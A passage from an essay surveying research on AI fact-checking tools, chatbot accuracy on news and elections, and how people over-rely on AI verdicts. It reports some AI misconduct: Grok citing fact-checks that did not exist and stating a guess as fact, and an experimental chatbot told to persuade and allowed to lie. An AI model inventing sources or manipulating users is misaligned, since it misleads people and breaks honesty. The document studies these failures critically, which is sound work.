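The model then has to decide what the evidence shows. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Without outside evidence, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and each rating category counts equally, however rare it is. Web search did not fix this, but giving the models good evidence chosen in advance helped a great deal. The scores are low partly because a model gets no credit for answering Mostly False when PolitiFact chose False.

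Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave the model DeepSeek-V3.2 249 articles twice, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable, and 94 of the verdicts changed. All 249 were real articles that the model had called fake the first time, so borderline cases were probably over-represented. Even so, an editor who runs such a check once can't know whether a second run would give the same verdict.

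The explanation readers see may not match the evidence. A Washington University in St Louis paper on Google's summaries found that the cited pages did not support about 11 per cent of the summaries' factual claims, according to Abu-Fadel. Some of those claims may be true, but a reader cannot confirm them from the cited pages. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents a more modest tool, part of a browser plug-in with more than 140,000 users. It takes a link or media file, returns signals such as the likelihood that AI generated it, and leaves the verdict to the user.

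Small failure rates add up over a check. If each of the five steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, only 77 per cent of checks finish without an error. An agent that searches again when the evidence is thin can do better.

### Caulfield's 82 photographs

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes how Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, ran a fact-checking agent in November 2026 on 82 photographs newly collected from X. They included authentic and fake images, old and new, some with misleading captions. He had built the agent over about a month, drawing on eight years of work on automated checkers, and had tuned it on a couple of hundred other items. It worked through the photographs overnight, unsupervised, and was finishing the next morning.

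One post showed a boy and a girl in a video game shop and claimed they were Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying *San Andreas*, a game in the Grand Theft Auto series, in 2004. It also claimed that the two singers had recreated the outing in 2026. The agent found an interview from March 2011 in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, which puts their first meeting around 2009. It also noticed that the children hold copies for the PlayStation 2, but the shelves behind the boy have green copies for the Xbox. It found that Rockstar, the game's publisher, had announced a North American release date of 7 June 2005 for the Xbox edition, so no shop could have had it on display in 2004.

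The release date and the interview refute the caption, but they don't prove that software made the picture. A real photograph of two other children, taken in 2005, could show the same shelf. The agent relied on distorted lettering on the cases, which suggested AI generation. SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google and some partners embed in pictures made by their image generators, is better evidence. Caulfield's software could not read the watermark, but he separately confirmed that the picture carried one, which showed that the agent was right.

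The agent also traced a picture of the actor John Cena in a red floral dress to a press photograph from a Melbourne film set, published in February 2023, in which he wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in Cena's hand, a truck's tail light and the wall pattern all matched. For a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened, Caulfield added the watermark check by hand, which took about thirty seconds. The watermark showed that AI had made or edited the picture, but not which part. Kennedy did wear a brace, and the finished check included a real photograph of him wearing it.

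Few human checkers would have thought to look up the Xbox release date, and Caulfield is right that no individual could do 82 such checks overnight. But he built the tool, tuned it and judged the results himself. He calls the checks brilliant and says they still require human validation, but he does not say how many contained mistakes. Many relied on older fact-checks, which he considers normal. Even if all 82 had been correct, a sample of that size could not rule out an error rate as high as about 3.6 per cent. In a stronger test, outside fact-checkers would grade the agent's work alongside human work without knowing which was which. The test would also count how many authentic photographs the agent labelled fake, which is the first thing a platform using it would want to know.

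### Chatbots as checkers

Most people who check something with AI ask a chatbot. Before the American midterm elections, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported for NPR, the American public radio network, on a study that put voters' questions to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Mode and AI Overviews. A political consultancy ran the study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9 per cent, the errors could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

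Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For a congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the study used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that its own comparison with the web version had given similar results.

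Chatbots did much better on propaganda. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard published a test of 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots challenged the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, while four search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, NPR's account of the test, that the AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google replied that the questions were rare and that many of the responses counted as failures still gave useful context.

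This result doesn't show how much chatbots have improved since a year earlier, when NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots spread false news claims 35 per cent of the time. The earlier audit used different questions and included other chatbots.

A false story about a monastery stays false, and fact-checkers have often published a rebuttal that a chatbot can find. Registration deadlines are harder to check because they differ between states and change between elections, and old pages that give previous deadlines stay online. Full Fact found this problem in Britain too, where its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented outdated information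 as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

The best AI models answer ordinary news questions with high accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions a day about emerging news to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for two weeks. The models averaged 88.1 per cent accuracy across 12,600 answers, and the best reached about 95 per cent. On a comparable test in 2022, the best systems scored roughly 60 per cent.

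A chatbot's error rate depends on how the test counts errors as well as on the model. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Longer answers are more likely to fail this test. If each statement a chatbot makes is 98 per cent likely to be right, about a third of its 20-statement answers will contain an error, though it could still score well on short questions.

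The largest recent audit by broadcasters used an even broader measure. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants. They found a significant issue in 45 per cent and sourcing problems in 31 per cent. The EBU was still using these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 45 per cent includes answers with missing context or opinion presented as fact, though critics of chatbots often quote it as the share of false answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* puts the share with major accuracy problems at a fifth. In the BBC's part of the work, which could be compared with an earlier study, the EBU and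 BBC report that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent.

### Grok's answers on X

X users can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether the post is true. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, this was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X integrated it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, between February and September 2025.

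To measure accuracy, they hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok-3, the model in use at the time, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the paper, with 100 posts, found a wider gap, 54.5 against 64.0 per cent. When professionals differ this often, agreement with them is a poor measure of truth. One can conclude only that Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did, not that it was wrong about four posts in ten. Contradictions between Grok and Perplexity are a better clue to the errors. On 13.6 per cent of the posts they both rated, one called the post true and the other called it false, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

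Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. The sample contained 19,042 original posts that were still online and that Grok had rated true or false. Grok rated 51.4 per cent of them true. When the researchers put 600 of the requests to Perplexity, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve. Two models may share the same mistakes, so this agreement shows only that Grok's verdicts were not random.

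These results favour AI checking on coverage. People on X doubt true posts about as often as false ones, and Community Notes cannot confirm the true ones, because its rules allow public notes only on posts that contributors consider misleading. Only 3.3 per cent of the questioned posts carried a public note, or about one for every thirty Grok answers. But Grok's answers gave readers little to check. About 30.4 per cent named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 per cent referred to unnamed reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

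### Why most flags can be false alarms

Most of these tests use claims that somebody had already doubted. An ordinary newspaper article consists mainly of true statements that nobody has reason to question, so a larger share of the same tool's warnings would likely be false alarms.

Suppose an article contains 200 factual statements, 4 of them false, and a checker catches 90 per cent of false statements but wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones. On average it will flag 3.6 of the false statements and 9.8 of the 196 true ones, so about 27 per cent of its flags will mark real errors. Most of the flags are wrong because the article contains 49 times as many true statements as false ones.

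If *p* is the share of statements that are false, *c* the share of false statements that the tool flags, and *a* its false alarm rate (the share of true statements that it flags), then the share of flagged statements that are false is *cp* / (*cp* + *a*(1 − *p*)). The table shows how much this share depends on *a* and *p*.

| Case, for 200 statements | False statements flagged | True statements flagged | Share of flags that are real |
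|---|---|---|---|
| 4 false, catches 90%, false alarms 5% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| 4 false, catches 90%, false alarms 1% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| 100 false, catches 90%, false alarms 5% | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 4 false, catches 90.8%, false alarms 34.3% | 3.6 | 67.2 | 5% |

The third row resembles the posts that people ask Grok to check, about half of which Grok rates false. The same tool can therefore work well on X and be a nuisance in a newsroom.

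The rates in the last row come from *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a study of the platform X that used GPT-5.4 to score how misleading claims were and tested the scores on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the model caught 90.8 per cent of the false and mostly false claims but also flagged 34.3 per cent of the true and mostly true ones. These false alarms hardly mattered for their sample, because more than nine-tenths of it was false. In an article with four errors, only about one flag in twenty would be real. The comparison is harsh, because someone had doubted even the claims PolitiFact rated true, and a model would raise fewer false alarms over routine details such as a street name.

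Even the tool in the first row is useful. If looking up a statement takes ten minutes, investigating 13 flags takes a little over two hours, while checking all 200 statements would take more than 33. But with four false statements and a 10 per cent chance of missing each, at least one would still get through in about a third of such articles. The flags also help only if somebody looks them up, which is harder to count on when nine or ten out of 13 are false alarms.

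An editor can lower the false alarm rate by telling the tool to flag only statements that the evidence contradicts, and not those for which it finds no evidence either way. This works well for claims about coal mines and release dates, but it also means the tool won't flag claims about things nobody has recorded.

### When the tool finds nothing

AI checkers can make mistakes when reliable evidence is not yet available. In October 2025 the American channel MSNBC showed footage of a "No Kings" protest, and Grok told users that the footage was from 2017, citing multiple fact-checks and a community note. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, the fact-checks did not exist, and the note was only a proposal that had passed no test and gave no evidence for the date. Grok had no reliable source to retrieve and treated a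 guess as an established fact. Two days later it gave the right year.

Grok has made similar mistakes with other news video. Full Fact found that it had mistaken a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv, and had dated the Metropolitan Police's video of a London rally to 2020. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined its record in the first days of that conflict. Indicator thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or image of conflict. The advice is sensible because the figures for Grok come mostly from posts that other people have had time to check.

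Grok does far better when human checkers have already verified the material. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Posts claimed that the pictures came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, began verifying the images within hours and traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counts 3 mentions of the service in Grok's replies on 27 February, 147 the next day and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April the total was 560, in 17 languages. ASL19 has an interest in the result and collected only replies that mentioned its own work, so the count doesn't measure how often Grok was right overall. ASL19 also notes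 that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material.

AI tools can also miss evidence because they can't read it. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6 per cent of fact-checking organisations said they block the programs AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6 per cent did not know whether they do. A chatbot that cannot open a fact-check may answer as if it didn't exist. Caulfield's agent couldn't read the watermark in the *San Andreas* picture for a different technical reason, which he could fix by hand. Language is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Chouhan pointed to tests in which ChatGPT did poorly in Bengali, Swahili, Urdu and Thai, but Caulfield told NPR that he often starts with chatbots partly because they find debunks in other languages.

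Time and better access will not help AI checkers verify a private scene that nobody recorded, such as a conversation over dinner. A search finds nothing whether the dinner took place or the reporter invented it, so a better model has no more evidence to use than a worse one. A tool could only assess how plausible the account sounds, and a competent forger makes an invented account sound plausible.

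An AI checker must still return an answer when it cannot check a statement, and either choice has a drawback. Suppose 30 of an article's 200 statements describe private scenes that the tool can neither support nor refute, and one of the 30 is invented. Flagging all 30 would give editors 29 false alarms, while passing them all would miss the invented one.

Some models made the first mistake in Lai's experiment. Lai gave four models the text of real articles, without search tools, and asked whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 called 20.9 per cent of 1,421 real entertainment stories fake, against 12.1 per cent of 379 real hard-news stories. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 17.5 and 7.4 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors. Rewriting the stories in a sober news style did not solve the problem. Lai read the reasons that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave for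 85 of their errors, and in 35 of them the model had treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. Such claims often are impossible to verify, but the models wrongly concluded that the stories were fake. Although DeepSeek called many real stories fake, it recognised only 51.3 per cent of 347 fake entertainment articles.

The accuracy figures in other studies barely measure this problem, because researchers can only score a claim if they know the answer. Someone was able to settle PolitiFact's claims, the voting deadlines and the debunked propaganda. A tool could score 99 per cent on all of them and still do no better than chance at telling a real dinner from an invented one.

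An AI checker's third possible answer is that it cannot tell. Grok seldom gives it. In Wack and Warren's sample, it declined to judge 2.1 per cent of the posts it answered and gave a mixed verdict on another 20 per cent. For a magazine story full of private scenes, an accurate tool would have to give this answer dozens of times, which would be useful if each entry named someone to ask. For the Super Bowl party in Fergus Falls, that would be the restaurant, with a telephone number taken from somewhere other than the reporter's notes.

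## When people follow an AI's verdict

How many errors reach readers depends on more than an AI checker's error rate, because a person usually decides what to do with its verdict. An editor can ignore a correct warning or accept a mistaken all-clear. In a series of experiments published in 2026, mostly with members of the public recruited online, participants accepted many wrong AI verdicts, particularly when a persuasive explanation came with them. But in the experiment closest to professional work, law students reviewed court files faster and more accurately with the AI's help.

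### Reliance and trust

An editor relies on an AI verdict by acting on it, for example by leaving a sentence in an article because the software found support for it. To measure reliance, researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer, or calculate how far people move towards it. If an editor estimates the crowd at a rally at 10,000, sees the software's estimate of 20,000 and settles on 15,000, the editor has moved halfway. Neither measure depends on whether the software was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats appropriate reliance as requiring people both to follow the advice when it helps and to disregard it when it doesn't.

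The informative cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree at first.

| The person alone | The AI's verdict | The person's final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong verdict when the person would have been right unaided. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct verdict and staying wrong. Many researchers define over-reliance more loosely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and ten of them used a definition that also includes cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. This inflates the over-reliance figure, since the AI didn't lead anyone away from a correct answer in those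 cases.

Trust in an AI, which researchers measure with questionnaires, only partly predicts whether people follow its verdicts. Editors on deadline may accept the verdict of a tool they distrust, or look up everything flagged by a tool they trust. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between participants' trust in an AI and how often they accepted its answers, and Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found one of 0.43. Squaring these correlations shows that trust accounts for about a third of the variation in reliance in the first experiment and less than a fifth in the second. A survey in which journalists report distrusting AI is therefore weak evidence of how they act on its verdicts.

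### When an adviser helps

Let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right. Let *g* be the gain in people's accuracy on those cases when they see its verdict, and *h* the loss in their accuracy on the rest. Then

change in accuracy = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

Suppose people become 20 points more accurate where the AI is right (*g* = 0.2) and 50 points less accurate where it is wrong (*h* = 0.5). If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, overall accuracy rises by 13 points (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13). On a harder set of cases, where the AI is right 40 per cent of the time, the same *g* and *h* lower accuracy by 22 points (0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.22). The AI improves accuracy only if the share of cases where it is right is greater than *h* / (*g* + *h*), which here is about 71 per cent.

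The loss can be much larger than the gain even if people treat good and bad advice alike, because people who are usually right without help have more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. Suppose checkers give way to the AI in 80 per cent of disagreements. Unaided, they are right on 75 per cent of the cases the AI gets right and on 62.5 per cent of the cases it gets wrong. The AI's advice then raises their accuracy by 20 percentage points on the cases it gets right (0.8 × 25) and lowers it by 50 points on the cases it gets wrong (0.8 × 62.5).

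Both values of *p* are realistic. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser tool for checking statistical claims in an article about films against the dataset behind it. The tool's automatic verdict was correct in 44 of 45 checks of true claims but in only 12 of 29 checks (41 per cent) of misleading ones. The researchers also planted a claim that the dataset could not settle, and the tool never labelled it "unverifiable".

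An AI can improve an editor's accuracy overall while reducing it on hard statements. Suppose an article contains 100 statements, ten of them hard, and the AI is right on 90 overall but only four of the hard ones. With the same *g* and *h* as before, an editor using it makes about 13 more correct judgements across the whole article but about two fewer on the hard statements. The editor would notice the overall improvement and probably keep the tool.

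A careful fabricator will already have cut whatever the software can refute, so the remaining inventions end up among the hard statements. If the software passes all of them, *p* for those statements is zero and the change in accuracy is −*h*. The size of *h* depends on what the checker would have done without the software. At Der Spiegel, checkers did not phone the people in a story and were already missing invented scenes, so *h* for those scenes would have been close to zero. At The New Yorker, a phone call would expose many such scenes, and a checker who skipped the call because of the software's all-clear would let them through.

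### Explanations and evidence

An early and much-cited experiment found little benefit from AI fact-checks. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines along with fact-checks by a popular model of the time (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023; published in the journal PNAS in 2024). The model identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model had mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure. Today's chatbots are more accurate and cite sources, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its finding about uncertainty may still be more relevant than the rest, since checkers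 still meet claims they cannot settle.

Newer experiments have tested what information should accompany a verdict. Warren and colleagues recruited 208 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each person judged eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, including one that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy it took to build. For each claim they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open in the same window. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third got no explanation.

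Participants followed 73.4 per cent of the correct verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference. They followed the AI more when it displayed high certainty, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8 per cent of decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to outside pages, and people clicked on the links only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

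Warren and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so their figures can't be used to calculate *g* or *h*. Participants could also avoid judging a doubtful claim by choosing more research, which they never had to do. Not everyone who had the documents judged them well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality.

Irons and colleagues found that an AI's explanation can seriously impair fact-checking. Their 162 participants, also from Prolific, checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study of the capercaillie, a large Scottish bird, had taken place. About 30 per cent of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had told the AI to produce plausible errors, such as replacing Scotland with Alberta. One group could open the full article, another saw the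 three paragraphs whose wording best matched the fact, and the third read an explanation by a second AI. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the facts were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that participants accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
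| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Wrong facts caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Correct facts accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The explanations almost halved the time people took, and the small drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. But people who read them missed most of the errors and were as confident in their judgements as everyone else.

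These figures can go into the formula, with *p* as the share of facts that are correct. Compared with the full article, explanations raised accuracy by about 7 points on correct facts and lowered it by about 33 points on wrong ones, so they would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 82 per cent of the facts were correct. In a newspaper article with 196 true statements and four false ones, 98 per cent are correct. Accuracy would rise by about 6 points, but the checker would catch an average of 1.6 of the false statements instead of 2.9. The formula treats a needless query and a missed falsehood as equal mistakes, but editors would not, so a newsroom has to track its miss rate separately.

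The design of Irons and colleagues' study probably exaggerates the harm. They told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. A model told to look for faults might have helped people find more errors. Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the full article, but they trusted the AI that had extracted the facts more than the other participants did (5.4 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). A checking tool could similarly make an editor think better of a draft that another model wrote.

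### Checking as a habit

Outside a laboratory, people can check an AI's answer, but many never do. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a button for searching the web. Half of the answers were right, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants opened. 82 participants consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 on none. Participants checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. Whether they checked depended mostly on existing habits, and people who trusted chatbots for information were less in the habit of checking.

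Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict participants' accuracy, but consulting another AI did. The researchers had picked questions on which search results were misleading. One asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot answered a mosquito, but the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot also tended to reject its answer, even when it was correct.

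Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style, which gave the same facts as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the answer was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot were about twice those for the neutral one, after allowing for differences in trust and other traits. The evidence is moderate, because the effect only just passed the usual statistical threshold and the warm style did not significantly lower accuracy on the same questions.

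Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that repeated bad advice teaches people caution only if they learn the right answers. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. After each conversation the student saw the correct answer. In the fifth, the chatbot argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. It persuaded 95 per cent of students if it had always been right, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong.

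Without feedback, people did not learn whether to trust the chatbot. One that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21 and 67 per cent. The researchers had warned participants that the chatbot might be wrong and told them to think critically. These persuasion rates are probably higher than an ordinary checking tool would produce, because the researchers had told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to lie.

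Editors find out late or never whether the software's verdict was right. A reader may write in about a misspelled name that the software passed, but if it passes an invented breakfast with the mayor, the correction depends on the mayor reading the article and complaining. As a result, editors can come to trust the software more on the sentences where it is least useful.

### Where assistance improved accuracy

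Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested AI assistance on 122 difficult questions, chosen because GPT-5-mini was least confident about them. The questions covered science, long documents, factual searches and the detection of deception. People working alone got 28.4 per cent right. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, got 38.3 per cent right, slightly above the model's own 37.7 per cent. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had right and by 5.3 points on questions it had wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. Weighted by the share of questions the model had right and wrong, these gains add up to the overall rise of 9.9 points (0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3).

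Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance. By the stricter definition it isn't, because people failed to catch the model's mistakes but did not become less accurate where it was wrong. Their accuracy also had little room to fall, since they got fewer than three in ten questions right on their own. Experienced checkers start from a much higher level, so the fact that accuracy didn't fall here is not very reassuring for newsrooms.

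The best evidence for AI assistance comes from a review of debt cases. When a company sues someone for a debt and they do not respond, an American court can rule for the company without a trial. This is called a default judgment. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases, and court staff have about four minutes to check each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that had ended in default judgments. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 per cent called for a smaller sum and 32 per cent needed amending before the court ruled.

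The team built an assistant that goes through a case file, which averages 55 pages, and marks each legal requirement as satisfied or not. It quotes the passages behind each verdict and highlights them in the original document. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of them, chosen at random, used the assistant. Their accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 points higher, at about 94 per cent against 88, and they worked 25.9 per cent faster. Accuracy improved most on requirements where reviewers had to search many pages for one fact. It was 88 per cent with the assistant and 78 per cent without it for the date of the last payment, and 95 against 86 per cent for the balance of the debt.

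Wrong advice misled some students, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the losses were smaller than the gains from its correct advice. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. They rejected 94 per cent of the requests for too much money, against 61 per cent for unaided students. They also made fewer errors on the most serious defects, those that would have blocked judgment altogether, both by turning away fewer valid cases and by missing fewer real defects. The counts are small, however, as only 11 cases had such a defect, and students with the assistant caught nine of them while unaided students caught eight.

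This result deserves more weight than the experiments with short trivia questions. The files were real, the participants had training and some legal background, and the comparison group was strong, since unaided students had more than twice as long per case as court staff do. The difference in outcome also makes sense, because the assistant alone was right on about 93 per cent of requirements, and at that rate *h* would have to be nearly 13 times *g* to cancel the benefit. The assistant also provided quotations that let a student confirm a verdict in seconds.

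The closest task in journalism is checking a draft against the reporter's transcripts and documents, and a newsroom could reasonably expect similar gains there. But the students and the assistant judged only what the company suing for the debt had filed. A consistent set of forged records would probably have fooled both, as Stephen Glass's fake business cards and newsletters fooled The New Republic.

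### Which remedies have evidence

The best-known remedy for relying too much on AI is asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list this among the methods that improved reliance, whereas displaying the AI's uncertainty and several common kinds of explanation had no effect in the research they reviewed. But all of Jones and colleagues' participants had answered first, and most still deferred to the AI on questions where they felt unsure. Judging first also uses up much of the time the software is supposed to save. Its more dependable benefit is that a newsroom with an editor's first judgement on file can see where the software changed the editor's mind and have somebody recheck those sentences.

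Showing sources works when the evidence appears beside the verdict. Most of Warren and colleagues' participants read documents that were one click away in the same window, and the law students had quotations from the file in front of them. Yazan and colleagues' participants had a search button, but nearly a third never consulted a source outside AI. Excerpts have a drawback when the answer draws on a whole document. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people checking lists and summaries did best with the full article, although their lead over the group with three paragraphs was not statistically significant. There is no source to show for claims about private events that nobody recorded.

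One good result supports withholding the verdict altogether. Participants who saw three paragraphs and no recommendation caught about twice as many errors as those who read an explanation. They also rejected about 16 per cent of correct facts, against 9 per cent for people with the full article. A newsroom can accept that, since a needless rejection wastes a few minutes and a published fabrication does far more harm. Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the model divided a question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. The gains did not depend on whether the model was right. But the paper is inconsistent on whether people saw the model's own answers to the parts, so hiding the answers may not explain the gains. The method also failed completely at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none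 about whether the AI in the conversation was deceiving its user.

Tone and format are easier to change. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, so a tool that marks a sentence without arguing about it should be easier to overrule. Their results on feedback suggest that newsrooms could also plant known errors in test drafts, run the software, and then show checkers which ones it missed. Few newsrooms seem to have tried this.

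### From crowdworkers to editors

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly people who take part in online studies for small payments. Irons and colleagues expect professionals who care about the quality of their data to be less inclined to accept an AI's explanation. Jones and colleagues' first experiment gives this some support, because people who had felt surer of their answers were harder to persuade. Each extra ten points of confidence, on a scale of 100, lowered the odds of giving way by about 11 per cent. An editor who has covered a subject for years should resist a wrong verdict on it better than a student guessing about probability, but the editor also has less to gain from correct advice, so expertise doesn't guarantee that the software helps overall.

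Editors at work are likely to question an AI's verdict less than participants in experiments do. In the experiments by Warren, Irons and Yazan and their colleagues, between 30 and 50 per cent of the AI answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. An editor whose software has been right for weeks has much less reason. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that had been right four times in a row argued for a false answer and persuaded 23 of 24 students. Editors also work to deadlines and check hundreds of statements, nearly all of them true. Professional editors have let invented quotations through.

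The experiments also didn't let participants phone a source. Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research but did none themselves, and Yazan and colleagues' participants could search the web but could not call anyone. All of them were judging documents, search results or the AI's own argument. An editor deciding whether to print the mayor's remark at breakfast can also call the mayor, and none of these experiments measured whether that call becomes less likely after an AI clears the remark.

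## Human and machine checks in a newsroom

Before an article is published, reporters usually reread their own copy and editors read it after them. A growing number of newsrooms also use software, such as a model that compares parts of the article with the web. Each check should catch some of the errors that earlier ones missed. But a check may catch none, either because the person responsible approved the article without checking it or because the check misses the same errors as the previous one.

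### Checks and sign-offs

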